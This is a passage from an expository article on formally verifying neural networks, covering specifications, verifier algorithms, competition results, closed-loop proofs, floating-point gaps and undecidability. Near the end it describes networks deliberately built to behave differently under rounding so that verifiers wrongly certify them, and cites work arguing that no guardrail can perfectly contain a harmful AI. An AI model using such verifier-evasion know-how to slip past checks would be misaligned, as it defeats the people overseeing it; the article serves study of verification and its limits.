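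A limit of 0.4 is large, and a smaller one leaves less room for this. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more prone to such errors than ordinary networks. A better measure of difference would be hard to construct. If a measure always placed a picture closer to every picture of the same digit than to any picture of another digit, anyone could classify a new picture correctly by keeping one labelled example of each digit and picking the nearest. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

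Local robustness also covers very little. Geng and colleagues took a test image of a 1 and found the most similar training image, which differed from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel. Changing that training image by 0.2 per pixel made the network classify it as an 8. A true guarantee around the training image can therefore only cover changes smaller than 0.2, which excludes the test image. In their comparison, the neighbourhoods of training images covered none of the test images.

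Requiring the same property around every possible image would be too strict. A series of tiny changes can turn any image into any other, so if no tiny change could alter the network's answer, the network would have to give every image the same answer.

### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues propose writing the rule about the network's internal state instead of its pixels. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on (its output is positive) or off. An activation pattern consists of a list A of units that must be on and a list D of units that must be off, and the remaining units are free. The specification for a digit d is then

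for all x: (every unit in A is on and every unit in D is off) ⇒ f(x) = d

Bollig's first small network shows why this can work. Its unit h₁ computes ReLU(a − b), so it is on exactly when a is larger than b. The statement "whenever h₁ is on, the output is a" is therefore true and informative.

To find the pattern for a digit, the team ran the training images of that digit through the network and listed the units that were on for at least 99% of the images and those that were off for at least 99%. For the digit 1, they proved that the network answers 1 for every possible image that fits the pattern, however far the image is from any sample. The pattern fitted 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) and no test image of another digit. This was the highest coverage among the ten digits, and the pattern for the digit 8 fitted only 71% of its test images. A looser pattern for the digit 1, using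 only units that were on for every training image of a 1 or off for every one, fitted 1,124 of the test images, but the verifier found altered images that fitted this pattern and for which the network gave a different answer.

Geng and colleagues call the result a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it comes from the network under test. The proof shows that a certain internal state always leads to the answer 1, and only the sample images connect that state with what people call a 1. The guarantee does not cover the other 176 test images, and the engineers would have to find the pattern again after any retraining.

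Another approach is to train a second network to recognise a condition that cannot be written as limits on pixels, such as "the road bends right". In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove that a driving network developed by Audi never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They trained a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends from values in the driving network's last layers. They then proved that the classifier never reports such a bend while the driving network suggests steering far left. They could not prove that the driving network never suggests driving straight on in such a bend.

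This proof holds only if the internal values stay within the range they had on the training data, which a monitor has to check while the car drives, and the classifier is always right. If there is a probability γ that the road bends right and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. The method fails altogether for some concepts. A classifier for traffic in the next lane did little better than chance, probably because the driving network had already discarded that information.

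*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) generalises the idea and suggests that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could publish reference networks for such concepts. Everyone would then make the same public assumption, but the reference networks would still have errors.

### Rules for the whole system

Seshia and colleagues recommend starting with the behaviour of the complete machine. Nobody can define a pedestrian exactly, but anyone can define keeping a distance. Their rule for an automatic emergency brake is

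always [car moving ⇒ distance to any obstacle > Δ]

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. Fremont and colleagues wrote Boeing's 1.5-metre limit in the same style. They also gave each simulated run a score for how far it stayed inside the limit or went beyond it, so that near misses showed up as well as failures. For the invented taxiing aircraft, the rule is that |p| ≤ 10 metres at every moment.

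Such a rule expresses what people care about, but a verifier can't check it on the network alone. It needs a model of how the aircraft moves and of the images that will reach the network. The rule also leaves open how accurate the network has to be, although algebra can sometimes supply a first answer. With constant errors of e metres in the offset and d degrees in the heading, the aircraft settles, as in the earlier 11-metre example, where the steering command is zero:

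−0.74(p + e) − 0.44d = 0, so p = −(e + 0.59d)

To stay within 10 metres, e + 0.59d must therefore lie between −10 and 10. Steady errors of 6 metres and 7 degrees in the same direction exceed this limit. Real errors vary, and an aircraft can overshoot before it settles, so the requirement has to be stricter. Seshia and colleagues warn that in their work, constraints derived from a system-level rule showed where to look for failures but were not a specification for the network.

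### A dataset as the specification

In many projects, the only written record of correct behaviour is a set of examples with answers. As a specification, it is

f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its correct answer. Anyone can check this by running the network n times. However, a program that had merely memorised the n images would pass, and a camera will practically never produce one of those exact images again. Labels can also mislead, and Geng and colleagues found MNIST digits that look alike to people but have different labels. In practice, engineers ask for a high percentage of correct answers rather than all of them, which makes the specification a statistical claim about images similar to the sample.

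Several of the stronger substitutes depend on such a dataset. The correct answers used in local robustness come from one, and Geng and colleagues' patterns and the Audi classifier come from labelled images. A wrong label, or a kind of weather missing from the data, can weaken a proof that looks purely mathematical.

### Writing down the operating conditions

Each of these rules needs a statement of when it applies. For a system in service, this is a document listing the operating conditions. For the taxiing aircraft, it would specify the taxiways, light, weather, speeds and maximum starting distance from the line. Every entry should be measurable. "Good visibility" has to be stated as a distance in metres, because otherwise nobody can tell on a particular evening whether the guarantee applies.

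Fremont and colleagues wrote their conditions as a short program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes and their probabilities:

- The time is anywhere from 6 am to 6 pm.
- In two thirds of runs there is no rain, and all six types of cloud are equally likely. In the rest, the rain setting is between 25% and 100%, with clouds to match.
- The aircraft starts within the first 2,000 metres of the runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it.

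This description is exact because the flight simulator has a setting for each entry. The team still had to choose which entries to include. They originally varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark, but dropped the mark from the description when it made almost no difference.

A real taxiway has no such list of settings. The document describes the world, but the network receives pixels, which also depend on dirt on the lens, glare from puddles and the age of the paint. The phrase "every image a camera could produce on this runway" is clear, but nobody can turn it into a test on 216,000 numbers. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established method for mathematically modelling the range of real images. Allowing every combination of pixel values would be exact but useless. Cheng and colleagues found that the verifier then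 always produces a counterexample, such as an image with no texture, which experts reject because no camera would record it.

Safe behaviour can be specified exactly if we know precisely how each situation produces an input. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) specify a set of states of the world and an observation process that produces the network's input from each state. They divide the states and the resulting inputs into small tiles, then compare the right answers with the network's answers on each tile to bound the error for every input of interest. This specifies correctness, not just stability, but it is only as accurate as the description of the observation process.

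### A generated runway

When nobody can write down the observation process, researchers can train a network to imitate it. Sydney Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer did this for the taxiing problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a generator, a network that produces images, against a second network trained to distinguish its images from the simulator's. The trained generator G turns four numbers into a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, the input size of their taxiing network. Two of the numbers are the offset p and the heading error θ, and the other two, written z, represent remaining variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

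Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs. The impossible phrase "every image" then becomes

every x = G(p, θ, z), with p, θ and z in stated ranges

The team proved that an aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline, the same limit as in the invented example. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays close to it.

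The proof covers the generator's images, so it applies to a real aircraft only if the camera's images are among them. To measure the gap, the team took each of their 10,000 training images and found the nearest image that the generator could produce. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the training images came from a simulator and covered a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of z after seeing their first results, because the generator produced flawed images at the extremes. This was sensible, but it changed the specification mid-proof. Their measure of nearness adds up differences between pixels, and as Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, two images can be close by such a measure and still differ in what matters.

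Despite these limits, the method replaces a condition nobody can state with one engineers can test by comparing real camera images with those from the generator.

### Whether AI can write the specifications

Most ordinary software has no full specification either. *AutoReSpec* (2026), which presents a tool for generating specifications, describes them as "largely absent in real-world codebases". In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Dodds argues that for most systems nobody could write one. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of operating systems are exceptions, because they have clear boundaries and people agree on what they should do. These are also the systems that engineers have verified.

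Dodds's main example is the PDF document format. It has a well-maintained standard, but programs that open PDFs also try to repair faulty files, and each does so differently. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, but it neither matched what existing programs do nor settled what they should do. When clients were asked whether their system should allow some behaviour, they often said they had never thought about it. Once proofs are easy to produce, Dodds expects verified compilers to follow quickly and progress then to stop, since "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." The large proofs of 2026 fit this prediction so far. Their specifications were mostly simple requirements, such as not crashing, or standards and security goals that experts had already worked out.

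Other researchers expect AI to do much of the drafting. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports and experts' unwritten knowledge. They want language models to collect these requirements and propose formal versions. Each proposal would be accepted or rejected on the basis of consistency checks, test evidence and human review. Every rule would remain traceable from the original regulation to the tests and monitors that enforce it. Galois also suggests, in *Generative AI for Specifications*, that AI help with writing specifications could change how engineers build systems.

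The drafts need careful checking. *LiveFMBench* (2026) found in May that language models and AI agents still failed to produce correct formal specifications even under favourable conditions. Stronger models have appeared since then, but a model can also copy a program's errors into the specification, and avoiding this doesn't depend only on the model's skill. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines models that read both the requirements and a program that may contain errors. For example, if the two-line program for the larger of two numbers had `a > 5` typed by mistake, a model misled by the code might specify "return a if a is above 5, otherwise b". The program would then pass verification because the specification contains the same mistake. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) adds that the usual tools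 check whether a program meets its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant.

AI drafting is therefore most useful when somebody already knows or has written down what the program should do, and a person can recognise mistakes in the draft. A model could also present awkward cases to Dodds's clients, though the clients would still have to decide what should happen in them. AI drafting helps least with the taxiing network's input, because specifying it would amount to writing the image-reading program.

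### The taxiing specification in three lines

1. Scope: every image that the camera could produce on the listed taxiways, in the listed light and weather. (Nobody can make this line formal.)
2. Network: the estimated offset is within E metres of the true offset, and the estimated heading error is within D degrees of the true one.
3. Aircraft: |p| ≤ 10 metres at every moment of the run, in all but at most one taxi run in a million.

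Surveyors can measure every quantity in lines 2 and 3, and engineers can work out suitable values of E and D from line 3 and a model of the aircraft. The allowance in line 3 permits the network to break line 2 on some images, so the list of operating conditions must include how often each kind of weather occurs. A network that fails only in heavy rain fails more often at a wet airport. To prove line 2, an engineer has to replace line 1 with something exact, such as small changes to sample images or the output of a generator. The safety claim should name that replacement.

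## Proving properties of the trained network

Once engineers have replaced "every image that the camera could produce" with an exact set of inputs, they can try to prove what the network does on all of them. The main methods can be shown on a network small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

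Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 3.

### Intervals and cases

Interval analysis, the method that needs the least computation, works out the range of each number in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to show that y never exceeds 3, even though the true maximum is 2. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. Interval analysis misses this because it computes a separate range for each unit and ignores that both depend on the same x₂.

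Interval analysis is sound but not complete. A sound verifier never declares a false property true, but it may fail to prove a true one, as happened here. A complete verifier can determine whether any given property holds, given enough time. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) points out that incomplete methods can handle larger networks.

Splitting the problem into cases, according to which units are on and which are off, gives a complete method. Two units make four cases:

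| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls under one of these cases, so y is at most 2 and the property holds.

A network of n units has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, though not all of them can occur if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer divides the square of possible inputs along a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Ten such units therefore produce at most 56 cases instead of 1,024. But with as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ combinations can occur, for example if the first unit is on whenever the first input is positive, the second whenever the second input is positive, and so on. Even the small collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu have 300 units each,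 and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer could check every combination.

### Searching for a counterexample

Constraint solvers search for an input that violates the property. For the small network, the solver looks for values that meet every condition: both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the two ReLU equations hold, and y is greater than 3. A solution would be a counterexample. If the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the property.

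All these conditions except the ReLUs are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, solves linear conditions efficiently. *Reluplex* (2017) extended it to ReLUs. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, allows them to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, and fixes the violations one at a time. On the small network, it might start with x₁ = x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 2. This gives y = 4, but both units receive zero and should output zero. Setting x₁ = x₂ = 1 makes h₁ = 2 correct, but h₂ should still be zero, which reduces y to 2. Changing x₂ to −1 makes h₂ = 2 correct, but then h₁ should be zero. The solver splits on whether a unit is on or off only when it has to keep repairing that unit, which avoids most splits.

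ACAS Xu was the main test for *Reluplex*, and competitions still use its ten rules. Checking four of the rules on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 queries. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), these queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three of the competition's seven tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Some of this speedup comes from better hardware, but the algorithms have also changed.

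### Bounds that keep track of the inputs

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound. Linear bound propagation replaces the range of each number with two straight-line formulas, one above it and one below. If the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

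where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Units that are certain to be on or off need no approximation. In the small network, l is −2 and u is 2 for both units, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which they couldn't do in interval analysis, and the property follows without splitting into cases. The lower bound depends on the choice of α. Setting α to 0 for both units gives y ≥ 0, and setting it to 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁. Which bound is more useful depends on the property, so modern tools adjust α step by step, much as training adjusts weights.

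Now suppose a stricter specification requires y to be at most 2.5. The straight lines only give an upper bound of 3, so the verifier branches, splitting first on h₁. If h₁ is off, y equals h₂, and the upper line for h₂ is at most 2, which finishes that branch. If h₁ is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on h₂ and gets 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂, both at most 2. This took three cases instead of four. The saving can be much larger in a large network. If the bound closes a branch after ten splits in a network of 300 units, the verifier does not have to check the 2²⁹⁰ combinations in that branch. Verifiers can also split the range of an input instead of a unit, which suits networks with only a few inputs.

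Tighter bounds reduce the number of branches. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, use the bounds already found to discard inputs that can't break the rule. In the example, y is at most x₁ + 2, so a violation of the 2.5 limit would need x₁ to be above 0.5. With x₁ restricted to the range from 0.5 to 1, both units receive numbers between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

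y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

which proves the stricter property without a single split. The developers added the technique to their verifier, α,β-CROWN, in 2025 and say that on one kind of control problem it more than halved the running time.

A verifier can also tighten its bounds by considering several units together. The separate lines allow h₁ + h₂ to be as large as x₁ + 2, but the four cases in the table show that it never exceeds x₁ + 1. Adding this inequality, known as a cutting plane, gives the exact maximum of 2 at once. Finding good cutting planes takes time, which has to be balanced against the time saved by exploring fewer branches. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN combines adjustable lines, cutting planes and branching on graphics processors, and it bounds other functions besides ReLU.

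### What NP-completeness means for verification

Researchers have proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and linear properties. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

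A network can encode such a formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one unit computes "a or b or c":

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The value computed for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 if none is. The values of m such clauses add up to m only when all the clauses are true, and a few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that proves the output can't reach m therefore also proves that no choice of values satisfies the formula. If a complete verifier were fast on every network, it could solve every satisfiability problem quickly too. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, every complete verifier is slow on some networks.

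The result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. For the 2025 competition, Edoardo Manino generated 100 networks from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and three tools settled all of them. The result doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers, because they may answer "unknown". Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, for example by penalising loose bounds during training, and if they can't verify one network, they can train another.

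The result means that nobody can promise in advance how long a proof will take. A single input is enough to disprove a property, but proving that no counterexample exists may require checking an exponential number of cases. The result assumes a network with a fixed number of steps. For recurrent networks, which can process inputs of any length, Bollig shows that no algorithm can settle every question.

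### What verifiers can settle now

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives the best picture of the tools. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 150 points. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 with these results, among others:

| Network | Weights | Property | Queries settled |
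|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about distances, directions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple formula | 60 of 60 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after small changes to an image | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to an image | 129 of 200 |
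| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Same answer after small changes to an image | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier settled every query about a network with 138 million weights, but fewer than two-thirds of the queries about transformers with under 80,000. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off for the inputs in question. If only one pixel changes slightly, most units keep their state and need no approximation. The percentages for the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer networks are lower than they would be on randomly chosen images, because the people who proposed these tests had removed the queries that a basic method could already prove.

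The taxiing network in the table is the one that Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer joined to their image generator. Six of the seven tools resolved all 60 queries, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other, but the proofs again cover only the generator's images. The larger taxiing network has two million weights and is no bigger than networks in the competition, so a verifier might well prove local robustness around some of its images.

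Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a larger contest with 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 queries. α,β-CROWN won for the sixth year in a row. Vibecheck came second, and two researchers at Stony Brook University built it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The competition also introduced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which removes the restriction that Alberti and colleagues had criticised. New tests include monotonicity rules for ACAS Xu, which compare the network's outputs for two related inputs.

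Large language models are far beyond this range. The transformers in the 2025 competition had two or three layers and classified small photographs with about 60% accuracy. Language models share their basic design, but the largest with published weights have about a trillion weights, over ten million times as many. Attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. Language models also feed each piece of text they produce back in as input, so small errors in a bound can grow over a long answer.

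The competition does include a test about language, but the proof covers only part of the system. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units decides from 30 numbers whether, for example, someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. The verifier checks only the small network, over ranges of input values that include the results for a set of rewordings. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries and found counterexamples in 647. A successful proof doesn't cover how the language model would convert a new wording into numbers, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

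### Proofs about the network and the machine together

All these queries concern single runs of a network, but a taxiing aircraft runs its network repeatedly. It reads an image, steers and moves, and its new position affects the next image. Sasaki describes a sister competition for such closed-loop systems, held in 2026 as part of ARCH-COMP. The usual tools start with a set of possible positions and headings, calculate a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach a moment later, and repeat. Each step adds some states that the aircraft could not reach, and after many steps the set can extend beyond the limit even though the real aircraft would never cross it.

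An invariant avoids this problem. For the taxiing aircraft, it would be a set of offsets and heading errors, all within 10 metres of the centreline, that the aircraft can't leave. Engineers would have to prove that from any state in the set, with any errors of up to E metres and D degrees in the network's estimates, the steering formula keeps the aircraft in the set. If they can, the aircraft stays within the limit however long it taxis. The verifier only has to prove that the network's errors stay within E and D, because the proof about the steering formula doesn't involve the network's weights.

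Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turned this division of labour into a general method called VerSAILLE. As *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) explains, the method starts from a control envelope, which defines which actions are safe in each state, and a proof in the proof assistant KeYmaera X that any controller obeying the envelope keeps the system safe. A simple envelope for a car would require it to brake whenever an obstacle is within its stopping distance. VerSAILLE derives a specification for the network from the envelope, and any network that meets the specification has the same safety guarantee, with no time limit. Teuber and colleagues applied the method to airborne collision avoidance, where it addresses whether aircraft that follow the network's advice stay apart, which the ten rules in *Reluplex* do not. It still assumes that the equations describe the aircraft's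 movements correctly.

Sirman and colleagues did something similar for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then recommends a dose. It has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 units. They aimed to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, S, however many doses the patient gets.

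In their model of the body, each dose makes the concentration rise to a peak and then fall. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so it equals K times the dose, where K depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume in which it spreads. The network therefore has to satisfy

for every concentration c from 0 to S: c + K·f(c) ≤ S

where f(c) is the dose. This is a linear condition on the network's output, so a standard verifier can handle it. The researchers used Marabou, a successor to the *Reluplex* solver. The rest of the proof, in the proof assistant Rocq, goes from dose to dose. When a new dose is due, all the earlier ones are past their peak and can only contribute less from then on. The new dose adds at most S − c, so the total stays below S until the next one, when the same reasoning applies again. A proof of this kind has no time limit,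 which is its main advantage over calculating reachable states step by step.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model treats the whole body as a single container, and the proof assumes that the measured concentration and the patient's constants are correct. The time between doses must also be at least as long as a dose takes to peak. The model assumes the drug is swallowed, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The theorem's total concentration also includes only doses given by the controller, so any drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is missing from the later totals. The same reasoning could probably cover this initial amount, since its concentration only falls, but the gap shows why someone should read even a machine-checked theorem.

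Sirman and colleagues trained the network on synthetic data and didn't evaluate how well it would treat patients. A network that recommended almost no antibiotic could pass the same safety check. They present the work as a demonstration of a method, and it succeeds as one because it reduces a question about an unlimited series of doses to one inequality about the network.

### Shorter proofs from knowing how the network works

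A verifier that treats the network only as arithmetic may check many cases that a person who understood the mechanism could skip. For example, Bollig's first small network, which returns the larger of a and b, has three ReLU units and so up to eight combinations of on and off. But two of the units always combine to give b, so anyone who notices this needs to check only two cases: the third unit on and the third unit off.

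To test the idea, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and tried to prove lower bounds on their accuracy (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes almost 17 million runs, and each additional number in the list multiplies the work by 64. The alternative is to show from the weights that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, and then to bound how much the other numbers can interfere.

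The team tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave better bounds. This suggests using proof length as a test of an explanation, since a false or incomplete account of the mechanism doesn't help shorten a proof. The main difficulty was noise, the small effects in a trained network that aren't part of its main algorithm and have no pattern a short proof could exploit. A short proof has to assume that these effects all combine in the worst way, which weakens the bound. A larger network would have more of them to add up.

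Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to check explanations of a network. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. They usually test a proposed circuit by fixing the activity of all the other parts and comparing the circuit's output with the full network's on some sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the two outputs differ by at most a stated amount δ for every input in a continuous region. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with shared inputs, so that the verifier α,β-CROWN can bound the difference between their outputs. They can also prove that the circuit still works when the activities of the other parts take any values that such inputs could produce.

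In their experiments on image networks, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input, while the verified circuits matched it throughout the stated region. They also show that it is easy to mistake a circuit for the smallest one that works. Suppose three parts output x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each x is 0 or 1, and the network combines them with "exclusive or", which cancels the two copies of x₁. Removing any one part can change the result, so all three seem necessary. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves the result unchanged, so the first part alone is enough.

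A verified circuit could make later proofs easier. If it differs from the network by at most δ, any property an engineer proves of the circuit with a margin of δ also holds for the network. However, establishing δ means verifying the network and the circuit together, which can be harder than a single query about the network. This is worthwhile only if the engineer wants to prove several properties over the same region. None of this work has come close to handling a network that processes taxiway images, but it suggests that understanding a network can make it easier to verify.

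### When the deployed program differs from the proof

The rounding that Cordeiro and colleagues warned about can make a proved property false in the deployed program. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, the softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), always rises as x rises. In the usual 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that the output never falls would therefore be correct for exact arithmetic but wrong about the program that runs.

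The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and the order can depend on the chip and the software library. The same network can therefore give slightly different answers on two machines. Kaulen and colleagues saw this in the 2025 competition, when some counterexamples broke a rule on one computer but not on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples and required the inputs to meet the specification exactly. This makes the results repeatable but doesn't establish which machine's answer is right.

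Researchers have exploited these differences. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs to a trained network that broke robustness properties a complete verifier had declared true. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic. A sum like the one above can trigger the change, because it gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

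How much rounding error matters depends on where the network came from. In a network trained in the ordinary way, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly where a property only just holds. If the taxiing network's error is provably at most 5.9 metres and the aircraft can tolerate 6, ordinary rounding is unlikely to push the error past that limit. But if the weights came from a supplier who might have tampered with them, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is much weaker evidence, even if the margin looks wide.

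Verifying the program itself, including all its rounding, would close the gap. Manino and colleagues tested whether existing tools for checking C code could do this. They assembled 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights, and ran eight leading software verifiers on them. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. Few verifiers could reliably handle networks with more than one layer. Giving the verifiers explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped. The tools have improved over the years, though not steadily, and the programs are now part of the main software-verification competition, so tool developers have a reason to work on them.

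The verifier may also contain bugs. One test in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as true, and CORA reported 18. Under one of the competition's two ways of checking counterexamples, both tools earned points for these answers. On the CIFAR-100 networks, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 properties, far more than any other tool, but counterexamples contradicted 19 of them under the more tolerant check. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A safety claim that cites a verifier's result should therefore state which method produced that result.

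PyRAT, which came third in both competitions, can reduce these risks by allowing for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. This keeps the bounds valid for exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues showed that it doesn't by itself cover the rounding and order of operations on the deployed machine. Engineers can also run the network in whole-number arithmetic and verify that version. Whole-number sums come out the same in any order, as long as they don't overflow.

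Because a verifier can have bugs, it should produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small separate program can check, just as the core of a proof assistant checks proofs. Kaulen and colleagues name certificates as a long-term goal for the competition. Sirman and colleagues want them for *Vancomycert*, whose Rocq proof currently uses Marabou's result as an axiom.

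## What the impossibility theorems rule out

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) says that checking a system's safety is coNP-complete, which is the counterpart of NP-complete for proving that no violation exists. Some checks will therefore take too long, but they are still possible. This result is much weaker than the view, held by some researchers, that better verifiers won't help because no guarantee is possible even in principle. The paper also makes a stronger claim, calling perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible".

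More serious arguments rest on undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs.

### Rice's theorem

The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no checker can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run for ever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs for ever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

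In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which an algorithm can easily decide.

The proof turns a checker for behaviour into a checker for halting. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program ever commands a full left turn. To find out whether some other program M stops, write this one:

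1. Run M without letting it move the wheel.
2. Command a full left turn.

The new program commands the turn exactly when M stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Rice's original theorem is about the results programs return. A program can do harm without ever returning a result, so Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version about the actions a program performs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, had already used the same construction to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it would harm people.

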